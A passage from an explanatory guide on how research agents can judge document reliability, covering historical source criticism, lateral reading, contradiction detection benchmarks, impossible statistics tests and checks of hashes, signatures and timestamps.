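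Other objections depend on knowing Roman history. The decree says that Constantine's "satraps" approved it, but satraps were governors in the Persian empire, and Valla had never read of a Roman one. He also looked for traces that such a large gift should have left. Many coins with Latin inscriptions survived from Constantine and almost all his successors, but Valla knew of none from the popes who had supposedly ruled Rome in their place.

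Some of Valla's objections fail because his copy of the text was faulty. He attacked the phrase "all the people subject to the government of the Roman church", asking how Constantine could call people subjects of the church before he had made them so. The edition of the *Decretum* that accompanies the English translation has "glorious Rome" instead of "the Roman church", which removes the contradiction. Valla also mocked the emperor for employing *concubitores*, or bedfellows, where the same edition has the word for guards. These differences probably come from copyists.

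An agent can make the same mistake when software converts a PDF into text. A lost minus sign or a shifted column can create a contradiction that isn't in the original, so the agent should check the original page before reporting one. The Donation also shows that a real forgery can contain innocent errors, so a good explanation for one flaw doesn't explain the others.

Valla was not neutral, since he worked for the king of Naples, who was in conflict with the pope. Renna's list of interpretations of his treatise includes an attack on papal power and a defence of the king. Valla's motives do not weaken his argument about Constantinople, because anyone can compare the two passages. An agent should make its warnings just as easy to check by quoting both passages and giving their locations.

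### Leaving the page to check it

Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, had doubted the Donation before Valla without relying on its contradictions. HistoryLab's *Discourse on the forgery of the alleged donation of Constantine* credits him as one of the first to notice that it did not fit other documents. A modern version of this approach is lateral reading, in which a reader leaves a web page soon after opening it and searches for what others say about it and its publisher.

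Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew named the technique after watching ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. They described the results in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019). In one task, participants compared an article on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US pediatricians, with one from the American College of Pediatricians. The College is a much smaller group that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, but its website looked just as professional.

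All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy the more reliable source, compared with half of the historians and a fifth of the students. The fact-checkers usually left the page quickly and searched for the organization behind it. Most of the others stayed on the page and studied its layout, references and logo. The groups are small. With only ten historians, the true rate for historians like these could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Still, the gap between fact-checkers and students is too large to be due to chance.

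The historians' poor results do not count against source criticism itself, because those who stayed on the page had left out part of the method. Langlois and Seignobos tell the historian to study a document alongside whatever other documents reveal about it, and to treat a lack of mentions elsewhere as a clue. If nobody quoted a supposedly early medieval charter before the seventeenth century, it may well be a later invention.

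Lateral reading would have worked less well than close reading for bixonimania, because by the end of 2024 the blog posts, the preprints and the Cureus article all appeared to confirm the disease. A reader who reached the first preprint's acknowledgements would have had no doubt that the disease was invented. Close reading is also necessary when a document is too new for anyone to have discussed it, or when a reputable publisher prints a wrong table. For example, a search about a national statistics office will confirm that the office is trustworthy but won't reveal the error in its table.

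Close reading has the opposite weakness. It could not have exposed the College as an unrepresentative group, because such a group can publish an article that doesn't contradict itself. It also could not have exposed the story about Gaussian 23, which was consistent. An agent therefore needs both methods, and it makes sense to start with a search about the publisher when the source is unfamiliar, because that search is quick.

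### When an inconsistency is a poor sign of unreliability

Documents written in good faith contain inconsistencies for ordinary reasons. Three equal groups, each reported as 33%, add up to 99% because of rounding. A study may recruit 50 people and report results for 47 because three dropped out. A page dated March can mention an event in June because someone updated it without changing the date. Some conflicts are only apparent, and Langlois and Seignobos advise checking whether two statements concern the same moment, place and people before treating them as contradictory.

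A good innocent explanation accounts for the details of the error. Langlois and Seignobos give the example of a garbled sentence in Seneca's letters, where scholars used to think some words were missing. The Danish scholar Johan Madvig remembered that early manuscripts had no spaces between words. A copyist had read the letters as *quidam et sapientiam*, which makes no sense in the passage, but they also spell *quid amet. Sapientiam*, which does. Madvig's solution is convincing because it adds nothing to the text and shows how the mistake arose.

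Careful forgers avoid contradictions, and they can now ask a language model to find and remove any that are left. This could eventually weaken the inference that a contradiction suggests forgery. Suppose a mismatch between text and table remains in 5% of genuine papers but only 2% of forged ones, because forgers check more carefully. By Bayes' rule, finding a mismatch would then multiply the odds that a paper is genuine by 2.5.

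Even so, the agent could not rely on the figure. When two statements really conflict, at least one of them is wrong, whether the author was dishonest or careless. An inconsistency is therefore much better evidence of an error in a particular claim than of a fake document, and an agent can act on the error without accusing anyone of fraud.

Disagreement between separate witnesses can even be reassuring. According to Langlois and Seignobos, two independent observers of a complicated event never describe it in exactly the same way, so identical details in the same order point to a common source. They put more trust in a few points of agreement between accounts that otherwise differ. An agent trained to penalize every disagreement would rate three copies of a press release above three differing eyewitness accounts. It might also flag an accident report for quoting two drivers who remember different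 speeds, even though the report's author made no contradictory claims.

Langlois and Seignobos consider extreme distrust almost as harmful as credulity. Their example is Jean Hardouin, a French Jesuit who decided that medieval monks had written the works of Virgil and Horace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a similar mistake with OpenClaw.

### A five-step response

These considerations lead to a procedure with five steps. The second bixonimania preprint serves as the example.

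1. **Notice.** The agent records both conflicting passages and where they are. The abstract divides fifty participants between two groups, but the table lists fifty in each.
2. **Look for an innocent explanation.** In a crossover trial, every participant spends time in both groups, so fifty in each would be correct. The abstract rules this out, because it describes different people in each group.
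3. **Check outside the document.** The agent looks for a corrected version, the authors and their institution. It finds no trace of Asteria Horizon University.
4. **Adjust confidence.** The agent stops relying on the trial's result. Because the university also seems to be invented, it lowers its confidence in the rest of the paper too. Bayes' rule gives a rough guide to how far.
5. **Tell the user.** The report might explain that the only trial found gives conflicting numbers of participants and names a university that could not be traced, so the answer doesn't use its results.

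The second step is the easiest to abuse, since a capable model can think of an excuse for almost anything. An explanation should count only if there is evidence for it, either in the document or elsewhere. For example, if the agent thinks a study may have used a crossover design, it should look for a description of that design. If it finds none, it should still treat the inconsistency as a flaw.

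The agent also shouldn't resolve a contradiction by picking a value in between. Langlois and Seignobos point out that if one person says two and two make four and another says they make five, the answer isn't four and a half. Likewise, if the text gives 50 participants and the table gives 100, neither supports reporting 75. When there are good reasons to doubt both statements, Langlois and Seignobos recommend drawing no conclusion, which for an agent means abstaining on that point.

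The table applies the procedure to common flaws. Its severity ratings are judgements, not measurements, and assume no outside checks have been done. They would be higher if the answer depended directly on the affected passage.

| Flaw | Usual innocent explanation | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages add up to 99 or 101 | Rounding | None | Ignore it |
| Wrong year or misspelled name in a citation | Typing error | Low | Find the correct work and carry on |
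| Hash without the file it came from | The publisher left out the file or moved it | Low, but the hash adds no support | Look for the file and otherwise disregard the hash |
| Event later than the document's date | Someone updated the document | Medium | Look for an earlier version and treat the date as uncertain |
| Total does not match its parts | Missing category or an old table | Medium | Look for a note or correction; otherwise give both figures or neither |
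| Text and table give different sample sizes | People dropped out, or the authors revised only one passage | High for the study's results | Look for an account of the missing people; otherwise do not rely on the results |
| Impossible statistic | Misplaced decimal point or wrong label | High for that statistic | Recalculate it if the data allow; otherwise leave it out |
| Cited source does not contain the claim | Wrong link or reference | High for that claim | Search for the intended source; otherwise treat the claim as unsupported |
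| Several pages cite one another | They all rewrote the same announcement | High for the claim of independent support | Trace the origin and count the pages as one source |
| Author admits to inventing the content | Satire, a teaching example or a test | Decisive | Do not use it as evidence for the claim |

The final report should mention only flaws that affected the answer or would have affected it if the agent had missed them. A user who receives twenty warnings about misspelled names may miss the one about the sample size. The agent can record minor flaws in a log of sources for readers who want them.

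### Stopping to ask or continuing with a caveat

If outside checks don't resolve a serious flaw, the agent can stop and ask the user, or continue and attach a caveat to the affected claim.

The best reason to ask the user is that they may know something the agent cannot find. If totals in a company's spreadsheet do not match, the spreadsheet's owner may know which version is current. The person who supplied a leaked memo may have the file its hash was computed from. Asking early also prevents an error from spreading through hours of later work, and it is more reliable than a caveat, which may disappear in a summary, as the verdicts in *LaunderBench* did. Asking is especially valuable before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment or publication.

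There are also good reasons to continue without asking the user. A user who asks about an unfamiliar preprint usually knows less about it than the agent does, and the agent may find a better source for the same claim. Many research runs are unattended, so a question at midnight could stop all progress until morning. Users who are frequently asked about harmless flaws would also learn to approve everything without reading.

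A rough calculation can help to decide between the two. Let $p$ be the probability that continuing would produce a wrong result, $q$ the probability that the user could prevent this if asked, $L$ the loss from a wrong result, $k$ the share of that loss that a caveat would prevent, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p \, q \, (1-k) \, L > c.$$

Suppose a user wants a long market analysis based on the spreadsheet with mismatched totals. The wrong total has a 30% chance of spoiling the analysis, redoing it would take ten hours, and a caveat would save half of that time. If the user has an 80% chance of knowing the right total, asking saves an expected $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 1.2$ hours, which easily justifies a fifteen-minute interruption. If the table comes from a stranger's preprint and the user has only a 5% chance of resolving the conflict,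 asking saves less than five minutes, and the agent should continue. These numbers are invented, and an agent's estimates of them would be rough, but they show that the value of asking depends heavily on whether the user can help.

For public sources, the agent should usually continue and add a caveat. It should ask the user if they supplied the document, if the whole answer depends on the disputed point and no other source can settle it, or if a high-stakes action will follow. It can often send the question and keep working on the parts of the task that don't depend on the reply. If no reply arrives in time, it can deliver the report without the disputed claim and explain why it is missing.

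## Checking a document against itself

A research agent can check a document against itself by listing its claims, grouping those about the same thing, comparing them, and recalculating any figure that depends on others. The agent needs a language model to read the claims, but ordinary code can do most of the arithmetic. Most of the tests described here use documents with planted internal inconsistencies, so they measure this skill more directly than the experiments with false but consistent pages. Models find most of the contradictions planted in short documents, but they also flag many consistent documents, and they have done much worse on whole scientific papers.

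### From claims to evidence

The agent should run the check while it has the page open, because its notes will usually keep only one of two conflicting passages.

1. Extract each claim. The agent records the entity, what the document states about it, the quantity, the unit, the date or period, any condition, and the exact words with their location.
2. Group the claims that concern the same thing, even if the wording differs. "Participants", "patients" and "n" may all refer to the same fifty people.
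3. Compare the claims in each group, after converting them to the same unit and allowing for rounding.
4. Recompute whatever the document gives enough information to recompute, such as totals, percentages, growth rates, durations and weekdays.
5. Return both passages word for word, with their locations and any calculation, so that someone else can confirm the conflict in seconds.

Conditions are easy to lose in the first step, and losing them creates false alarms. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a system for finding contradictions in organizations' policies, counts two rules as contradictory only if both apply in some situation and nobody could obey both in it. Under this definition, a leave rule for professors doesn't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff, because the two never apply to the same person.

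For statements of fact, the equivalent question is whether both could be true. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) lists pairs of statements that a model wrongly marked as conflicting. In one pair, polls show that a sizable part of the Chinese public is sceptical of a constitutional change or opposes it, while a party newspaper reports that most people support it. Both can be true because a large minority can have doubts about a change that the majority supports. In another pair, the head of the Catholic Church in the Philippines criticizes an anti-drug campaign, while most religious leaders have stayed silent about it.

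Rounding needs an explicit allowance. If a document rounds $n$ rows $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their total $T$ to the nearest unit $u$, each figure can be off by up to $u/2$, so the total is compatible with the rows when

$$\left|T - \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right| \le \frac{(n+1)\,u}{2}.$$

Three groups of 33% add up to 99%, which is 1 point below the total of 100% and within the allowance of 2. Exact counts of people or households get no allowance.

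### Why grouping comes before comparing

Comparing every claim with every other quickly becomes expensive. A document with $N$ claims has

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the work. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) puts the cost at 435 model calls for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100, before any repeated calls to guard against mistakes by the model. Sorting the 100 claims into 20 groups of five leaves ten pairs per group, or 200 in total. If groups stay about the same size as documents get longer, the work grows only in proportion to the length.

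CLASH compares each clause only with the clauses most similar to it. A language model first adds a sentence of context to each clause, because a clause such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could concern leave, overtime or purchases. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar passages get similar numbers, then finds the 25 most similar clauses for each one. For one local government's 100 personnel documents, which contain 1,755 clauses, this reduces the number of pairs to check from about 1.54 million to about 31,000.

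Contradictory clauses can use quite different words, so for each clause the system also writes an imaginary one that would contradict it, and favours real clauses that resemble the imaginary one. A small model then discards the implausible pairs. The agent cannot recover a contradiction that this stage drops, and this stage dropped eight of the 100 that Sami and colleagues planted in the local government's documents.

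A stronger model judges the remaining pairs. Given only the two clauses, GPT-5.1 confirmed 81 of the planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. Given the five clauses before and after each one as well, it confirmed 76 and raised five false alarms. Policies often state a rule in one sentence and its exception in the next, so the surrounding text resolves many apparent conflicts. The false-alarm count excludes most pairs that involve a planted clause, so the true number may be higher.

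Giving the model search tools at this stage lowered its F1 score, which combines the share of contradictions found with the share of flags that are right, from 0.84 to 0.69. Sami and colleagues attribute the drop to unrelated text that the tools brought in, which the model then used to explain away real conflicts. An agent looking for an innocent explanation should therefore start with the text around the two passages.

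About half of these contradictions were between different documents, so they do not meet the definition of an internal inconsistency. The models found 82–94% of the contradictions within a single document but only 55–59% of those between documents. The system also found contradictions that nobody had planted. For example, one University of South Florida regulation allows pay increases only for employees in pay status, but guarantees people returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases they missed.

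### A notice with four flaws

The following official notice is invented.

> **Northmere Water Authority, Notice 114/26**
> Issued Wednesday 2 December 2026
>
> (1) The Authority will shut off the water supply on Monday 6 December 2026 from 08:00 to 14:00.
>
> (2) The work follows an inspection that engineers completed on Friday 4 December 2026.
>
> (3) The shutoff will affect 1,240 households in East Quay, 860 in Millgate and 415 in Parkside, for a total of 2,615.
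>
> (4) Tap water will be safe to drink without boiling as soon as the supply returns.\*
>
> \* Residents must boil drinking water until noon on 8 December.

It contains nine main claims and therefore 36 pairs. Three claims are about dates, four about households and two about drinking water, which leaves ten pairs to compare. The dates belong together even though they concern different events, because a conflict in their order can cut across topics. The agent would return this record:

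| Check | First passage | Second passage | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | "Monday" (line 1) | "6 December 2026" (line 1) | 6 December 2026 is a Sunday |
| Order of events | "Issued Wednesday 2 December 2026" (heading) | "completed on Friday 4 December 2026" (line 2) | The inspection ends two days after the notice |
| Total | "Total: 2,615" (line 3) | 1,240; 860; 415 (line 3) | The rows add up to 2,515 |
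| Footnote | "safe to drink without boiling" (line 4) | "must boil drinking water" (footnote) | None needed |

An agent can catch the weekday error without a calendar, because if 2 December is a Wednesday, as the heading states, then 6 December is a Sunday. A date function confirms the heading but doesn't show whether the author meant Sunday the 6th or Monday the 7th. If a user asks when to store water, the agent should mention both days.

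The inspection date may have an innocent explanation, since the Authority could have updated the notice on 4 December and left the old issue date in place. Only evidence from outside the document, such as an archived copy, could confirm this.

The total is too high by exactly 100, which suggests one wrong digit, in either the total or a row. A difference equal to the value of one row often means that someone left that row out or counted it twice, and a difference divisible by nine may mean that someone swapped two neighbouring digits. The agent can use these patterns to decide where to look, but they do not prove which figure is right.

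Footnotes often add a legitimate exception, so the agent should check whether any reading satisfies both passages. Here none does, because the supply returns before noon on 8 December whichever day the work takes place. Until the Authority resolves the contradiction, the agent should tell residents to boil their water, since following the footnote unnecessarily is a minor inconvenience and ignoring it could make someone ill.

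### Impossible averages and p-values

Some figures are impossible even though nothing else in the document contradicts them directly. The GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) test, which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, checks averages of whole numbers. If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their answers must add up to a whole number, and the mean is that sum divided by 28.

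Suppose a paper reports a mean of 5.19. Multiplying by 28 gives 145.32, so the real sum would have to be 145 or 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of 28 whole-number answers has a mean of 5.19. In general, a reported mean $M$ is possible only if some whole number $k$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right) = M,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and the rounding uses as many decimal places as the paper does.

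The test is stronger for small samples. With 28 answers, only 28 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so a mean invented at random would fail 72% of the time. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal value is possible and the test can't detect anything.

The test does not apply to weighted averages or to measurements such as weights or reaction times, which are not whole numbers. It also depends on having the correct number of answers. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, a mean of 5.19 is possible, because 140/27 rounds to 5.19. If each person's score is the average of three questions, there are 84 answers, and 436/84 also rounds to 5.19. The agent should check for missing answers and multi-question scales before it reports a failure.

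Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible mean in 36 of the 71 psychology papers they could test. A single impossible mean is therefore common in published papers and gives little reason to suspect fraud.

A percentage of people is an average of zeros and ones, so the same test works for it. In a group of 28, no number of people rounds to 45%, since 12 people are 43% and 13 are 46%.

A program called statcheck does a similar job for significance tests, which psychology papers report in a standard format, such as t(28) = 2.20, p = .01. The program finds these strings, recalculates the p-value from the other two numbers, and flags any mismatch. In this example, the correct two-sided p-value is about .036. Statcheck misses results in unusual formats and can wrongly flag one-sided tests or p-values adjusted for multiple comparisons. Since the models in Pradhan and Goley's test usually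 missed impossible p-values, an agent should leave this check to code.

### How well models find contradictions

The usual starting point for measuring this skill is ContraDoc, a dataset that Jierui Li, Vipul Raheja and Dhruv Kumar released in 2024. It has 449 documents with one planted contradictory sentence each and 442 clean documents, drawn from news, Wikipedia and stories. The documents are short, averaging 37.5 sentences. One of its eight types of contradiction covers conflicts with facts about the outside world, so a few of its cases are not internal inconsistencies.

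In January 2026, *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues) tested several ways of prompting GPT-4o on this dataset. That autumn, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues) ran a much newer model, GPT-6 Sol, and asked it for a verdict and a probability without an explanation.

| Model and method | Contradictory documents flagged (%) | Clean documents flagged (%) |
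|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 76 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, majority of several attempts | 79 | 30 |
| GPT-4o, asked to review its answer | 67 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Sol, verdict only | 69 | 13 |

Surprisingly, GPT-6 Sol does little better than GPT-4o with a second look. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues did not ask for quotations or a step-by-step comparison, and some of ContraDoc's contradictions may be too subtle for any reader to be sure of. The result does not show how well GPT-6 Sol would do with the five-step procedure, which nobody seems to have tested on it.

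Even a false-alarm rate of 13% is a serious problem when contradictions are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents contradict themselves. An agent with GPT-6 Sol's rates would flag 69 of them and 117 of the 900 clean ones, so only 37% of its flags would be right. If the agent must quote both passages behind each flag, the user can quickly dismiss the other 63%.

GPT-6 Sol's detection rate varied widely with the kind of contradiction. It caught 90% of contradictions involving a negation or a number, 71% of those involving other content or facts, and 40% of those involving a change of opinion or emotion. It also caught 93% of contradictory sentences that the dataset's authors had inserted into a document, but only 53% of those that replaced an existing sentence. Insertions may be easier to notice because the original statement often remains to contradict them. Replacements are probably more typical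 of altered official documents, where someone has changed a figure and left no trace of the old one.

A correct verdict can also rest on the wrong evidence. When GPT-4o correctly flagged a contradictory document, it failed to quote the planted sentence about 30% of the time. Tan and colleagues tried to improve this with redact-and-retry. The model quotes the sentences it considers contradictory, a program deletes them, and the model searches the remaining text. This repeats until the model finds nothing more. A final call then removes weak candidates from the quoted sentences.

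This raised the share of contradictory documents in which GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence from 54% to 57%. Without the final filter, the share reached 63%, but GPT-4o then quoted more than six sentences per document. The false alarm rate stayed at 40% because the first answer still determined whether a document was flagged. With the filter, on average only 38% of the sentences GPT-4o quoted from correctly flagged documents counted as correct. This scoring is strict, because ContraDoc marks just one sentence of each conflicting pair, so an agent that properly quotes both can score at most 50%.

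Financial documents are closer to what a research agent reads. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 documents, most of them Chinese. The errors include impossible dates such as 31 April, conflicting dates, and growth figures that differ between text and table. Other errors concern terminology or law and are not internal inconsistencies.

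For the errors that required comparison or calculation, GPT-4o found more than the human checkers did (57% versus 44%), but only 28% of its flags were right, compared with 85% of theirs. It might therefore work well to have a model propose conflicts and a person or a stricter second check confirm them.

In one false alarm, GPT-4o marked "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's first-quarter 2025 report, presumably because its training data ended earlier. To avoid this, an agent should get today's date from its system and use code to compare other dates with it.

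He and colleagues ran the GPT models in May 2025, so the scores are out of date, but later systems should still be tested for the effect of length seen here. The best F1 score was about 60% on short industry reports and below 17% on company bylaws and prospectuses, the longest documents. These document types differ in more than length, so length may not explain the whole gap.

### Scanning a whole scientific paper

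An agent asked what dose the mice in a study received can search for the dose, but an agent asked to find errors in a paper has to read all of it and work out which passages should agree. *Not Search, but Scan* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) introduces ScholScan, a benchmark that tests the second task with 1,800 questions about 715 papers in 13 scientific fields. Each question names a broad category of error, and sometimes a section of the paper, but not the error itself.

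Some questions come from accepted papers that Gemini 2.5 Pro edited in several places to create an error. Others use errors that reviewers had pointed out in rejected papers. Ten experts checked the questions and threw out 1,700 of the original 3,500. In one example, a figure gives a drug dose of 1.5 mg/kg and a later figure gives 15 mg/kg. In another, a sample is concentrated 200-fold, so 200 microlitres of it should equal 40 millilitres of the original, but the paper gives 20. Other categories of error, such as generalizing from one strain of mice to all patients, are flaws in method and not contradictions.

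The scoring is strict. An answer's score is

$$S = D \sqrt{L R}\, P(n),$$

where $D$ is 1 if the model found the target error and 0 otherwise, $L$ and $R$ measure the quality of its evidence and reasoning, and $P(n)$ is a penalty for reporting $n$ other errors:

$$P(n) = 0.9^{\min(n,2)} \exp\left(-0.6\,[\max(n-2,0)]^{1.5}\right).$$

An otherwise perfect answer keeps 81% of its score if it reports two errors that are not in the answer key, but only 15% if it reports four. This discourages guessing, but a paper that reviewers rejected may well contain several real errors, and a model loses points for reporting any that are not in the key.

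Of the fifteen models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 30.3 out of 100, when reading the papers as text. GPT-5 came second with 22.5, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 5.7. Because the scores include penalties, Gemini may have found considerably more than 30.3% of the errors. All of these models are from 2025.

Calculations and formulas were among the weakest categories, with no model scoring above 13.8. Text conversion partly explains this, since GPT-5 scored 13.8 in this category from page images but only 4.7 from text. GPT-5 did better from text overall, so an agent should read the text but recompute tables and formulas from the page image.

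Search-based retrieval, in which a program picks the most relevant parts of a paper for the model to read, hardly helped, and it lowered Qwen3-235B's score from 17.4 to between 6.8 and 16.7, depending on which of four methods was used. The best method's top five results contained only 48% of the relevant material. A method that finds each of two conflicting passages about half the time, independently, would return both only about a quarter of the time.

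The underlying problem is that retrieval returns text that resembles the query, and a request to find inconsistent references resembles neither "1.5 mg/kg" nor "15 mg/kg". CLASH gets good results from similarity search because it uses every clause as a query, so a passage about one approval rule retrieves the others. An agent that first reads the whole paper and extracts its claims can do the same, searching for other mentions of the dose once it knows the dose matters.

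Finding the right pages is only part of the difficulty. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B exactly the pages it needed, its score rose only to 24.5. Retrieval did help one system, VRAG-RL, a small model trained to alternate between looking at pages and reasoning about them. It scored 10.9 from page images, while the much larger Llama 4 Maverick scored 7.0 without retrieval. Although 10.9 is still low, the result suggests that the agent should be able to choose its next passage based on what it has just read.

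### Planted errors in business files

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (May 2026) tested agents on 70 business tasks, each with two to four source files. They planted realistic mistakes in the files, including inconsistent units and footnotes that contradict the main text. The agents had to notice these while working on the business task. This is closer to real work than a direct request to find contradictions, because a consultant's clients rarely make that request.

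One task asks how a call centre compares with its best competitors. In a presentation, the top competitors' average call is 5.5 minutes. According to a footnote in a policy document, that figure excludes some of the time spent on complex calls, and the true average is 6.2. The client's average is 6.8 minutes. An agent that misses the footnote reports a gap of 1.3 minutes when the real gap is 0.6, and may recommend the wrong remedy.

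Experts accepted only 15.7% of the reports by OpenAI's o3-deep-research and 12.9% of those by each of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their written comments mention a missed trap in 10 of the 70 tasks for o3, 13 for Gemini and 24 for Claude. These counts are a rough measure of missed contradictions, because the traps also include calculation pitfalls and because the language model that sorted the comments into categories often disagreed with a simpler program that did the same job. Claude failed to read the files in 27 tasks, which may explain some of the traps it missed. Asthana and colleagues report no results on matching files without the mistakes, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

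The paper itself contains errors of the kind it tests for. It describes Gemini's 74 zero marks as more than the other two agents' combined, but the table lists 35 and 62 for those two, a total of 97. It also ranks the agents in opposite orders, with o3 first in the main results and last in an appendix.

Recalculating the scores settles the second conflict. Without the penalty for zero marks, an agent's overall score is the average of the percentage of automatic checks it passed and its expert rating as a percentage of the maximum. This gives about 61.6 for o3 and 50.1 for Claude, which supports the main results. The appendix text is probably left over from an earlier version of the study, since it refers to 42 attempts per agent, while the main results have 70.

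Another error could affect the grading. The answer to a task about manufacturing costs multiplies 103 rupees per unit by 1,500,000 units and gets 154.5 crore. A crore is ten million, so the correct figure is 15.45 crore, unless the production volume is missing a zero. The final recommendation doesn't change, because it depends on a saving of 12%. But a grader who relied on the published figure would mark an agent wrong for converting the units correctly.

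## Checking hashes, signatures, dates of origin and references

A research agent can check a document's hash, signature, date and references against files, archives and registries. Each check can confirm the detail, refute it, or leave it unverified because the agent has nothing to compare it with. An unverifiable detail isn't necessarily false, but it doesn't support the document. The evidence on these checks comes mostly from real files and published papers, not from experiments that plant false claims or contradictions. It shows how common the flaws are and how well tools find them, but not how often research agents run the checks without being told to.

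### What a matching hash proves

Each cryptographic hash function produces hashes of a fixed length, however long the file is. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a US government standard, defines several of these functions, including the widely used SHA-256. A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, and each hexadecimal character (0–9 or a–f) stands for four bits, so the hash is 64 characters long.

A hash function such as SHA-256 is useful because nobody can feasibly find a file that produces a given hash, or two different files that share one. Even a small change to a file gives a different hash. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" starts with `2cf24dba`, but with a line break after the word it starts with `5891b5b5`. If the agent's file produces the expected hash, it is therefore identical to the file that someone originally hashed. A match doesn't show who wrote the file, when they wrote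 it, or whether its contents are true.

The check has four steps:

1. **Check the form.** A SHA-256 hash must have exactly 64 hexadecimal characters. *StringLLM* (2024) lists the lengths for other functions, including 32 for MD5 and 40 for SHA-1. A function called BLAKE2s also produces 64, so the length can rule out a function but can't identify one.
2. **Find the file.** The agent needs the original file, because text copied from it may have different spaces and line breaks.
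3. **Recompute the hash with a tool.** Code should compare all 64 characters. A forger can match the first eight by making about four billion small variations of a file, which takes an ordinary computer minutes.
4. **Find out who published the hash.** If the hash is on the same web page as the file, anyone who can replace one can replace the other. A hash in a newspaper or a court filing is better evidence, because the file's author can't change it later.

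A mismatch at step 3 shows that the agent has a different file, but not that someone tampered with it. The publisher may have corrected a typing error and forgotten to update the hash.

MD5 and SHA-1 are weaker because researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. A dishonest author could prepare such a pair, publish the hash, and later swap one file for the other. Both functions can still detect accidental damage.

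### Why the agent needs a tool

A model can't tell whether a hash is real by reading it, because an invented one looks just as random. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) include hashing in a test of when agents need tools. They assume that a model may remember the hash of a common word but can't work out one it hasn't seen.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b work out MD5 hashes step by step. Tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four numbers correctly through 196 calls. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a hash got it right. Another 71 sessions produced no hash, although the researchers had aborted some of them.

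The inputs were also very short, at most 55 bytes. A page of 3,000 bytes would take about 9,200 calls. If each call had a 99.99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole run would succeed with probability

$$0.9999^{9200} \approx 0.40.$$

An ordinary program hashes the page almost instantly. This is also much safer than having the model compute the hash, since a single mistake by the model would look like evidence of tampering.

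The agent's instructions should require it to use a tool to check hashes, even if they discourage tool use elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found that telling models to use tools sparingly made them skip necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones.

### Four suspicious hashes

Suppose a press release gives a SHA-256 hash for a report but prints 63 hexadecimal characters instead of 64. The printed hash is wrong, but the cause is usually harmless, such as software dropping a character when it converted a PDF into text. If the agent has the report, it can compute the correct hash. If removing one character from that hash gives the printed string, the agent almost certainly has the right file. A 44-character string may not be an error, because a SHA-256 hash has 44 characters when written in Base64, a different notation.

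Another publisher prints this hash for a forty-page report:

`e3b0c44298fc1c149afbf4c8996fb92427ae41e4649b934ca495991b7852b855`

This is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, which is always the same, so the agent can tell without the report that the hash doesn't belong to it. The publisher's software probably computed the hash before the file had finished uploading. The report may be sound, but the hash doesn't confirm that. An agent can keep a short list of such values, including the MD5 equivalent, `d41d8cd98f00b204e9800998ecf8427e`.

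A well-formed hash with no file, like the one in the leaked memo mentioned earlier, can't be verified and is almost no evidence either way, because a forger can type 64 random characters as easily as an honest source can supply a real hash. The agent can search the web for the string, which sometimes leads to the file. If it finds nothing, it should report that no file is available to check the hash against, rather than call the hash fake.

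The strangest case is a document that supposedly contains the SHA-256 hash of its own full text. Writing the hash into the text changes the text, and that changes the hash. If $T(h)$ is the text with the hash $h$ written in and $H$ is the hash function, the author needs a value that satisfies

$$H(T(h)) = h.$$

There are $2^{256}$ possible values, and each has a chance of about $1/2^{256}$ of working. A solution may well exist, but finding it would take far more computing than anyone has. (Hobbyists have made files that display their own MD5 hash, but only by exploiting that function's weaknesses.) Taken literally, the claim is almost certainly false. The innocent explanation is that the author hashed the text before adding the line with the hash, which the agent can test by deleting that line and recomputing. A match would confirm the explanation, but a mismatch would leave the hash unverifiable,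 because the agent doesn't know exactly which spaces and line breaks the author's version had.

### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature connects a file to a signer. The signer's software hashes the file and combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A certificate links the public key to a name and is issued by an organization that the checking software trusts.

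A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but the content may still be wrong. Anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures until the issuer revokes the certificate, and even afterwards if the checking software ignores revocations. The agent should check that the name on the certificate is the expected one and that the certificate is still valid.

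To create a trusted timestamp, an independent service signs the file's hash together with the current time. This shows that the file existed by then, but not when someone wrote it. A forger could write a memo today, date it 2019 and get a genuine timestamp for it. A genuine timestamp from 2019 would rule out a later forgery.

### Content credentials

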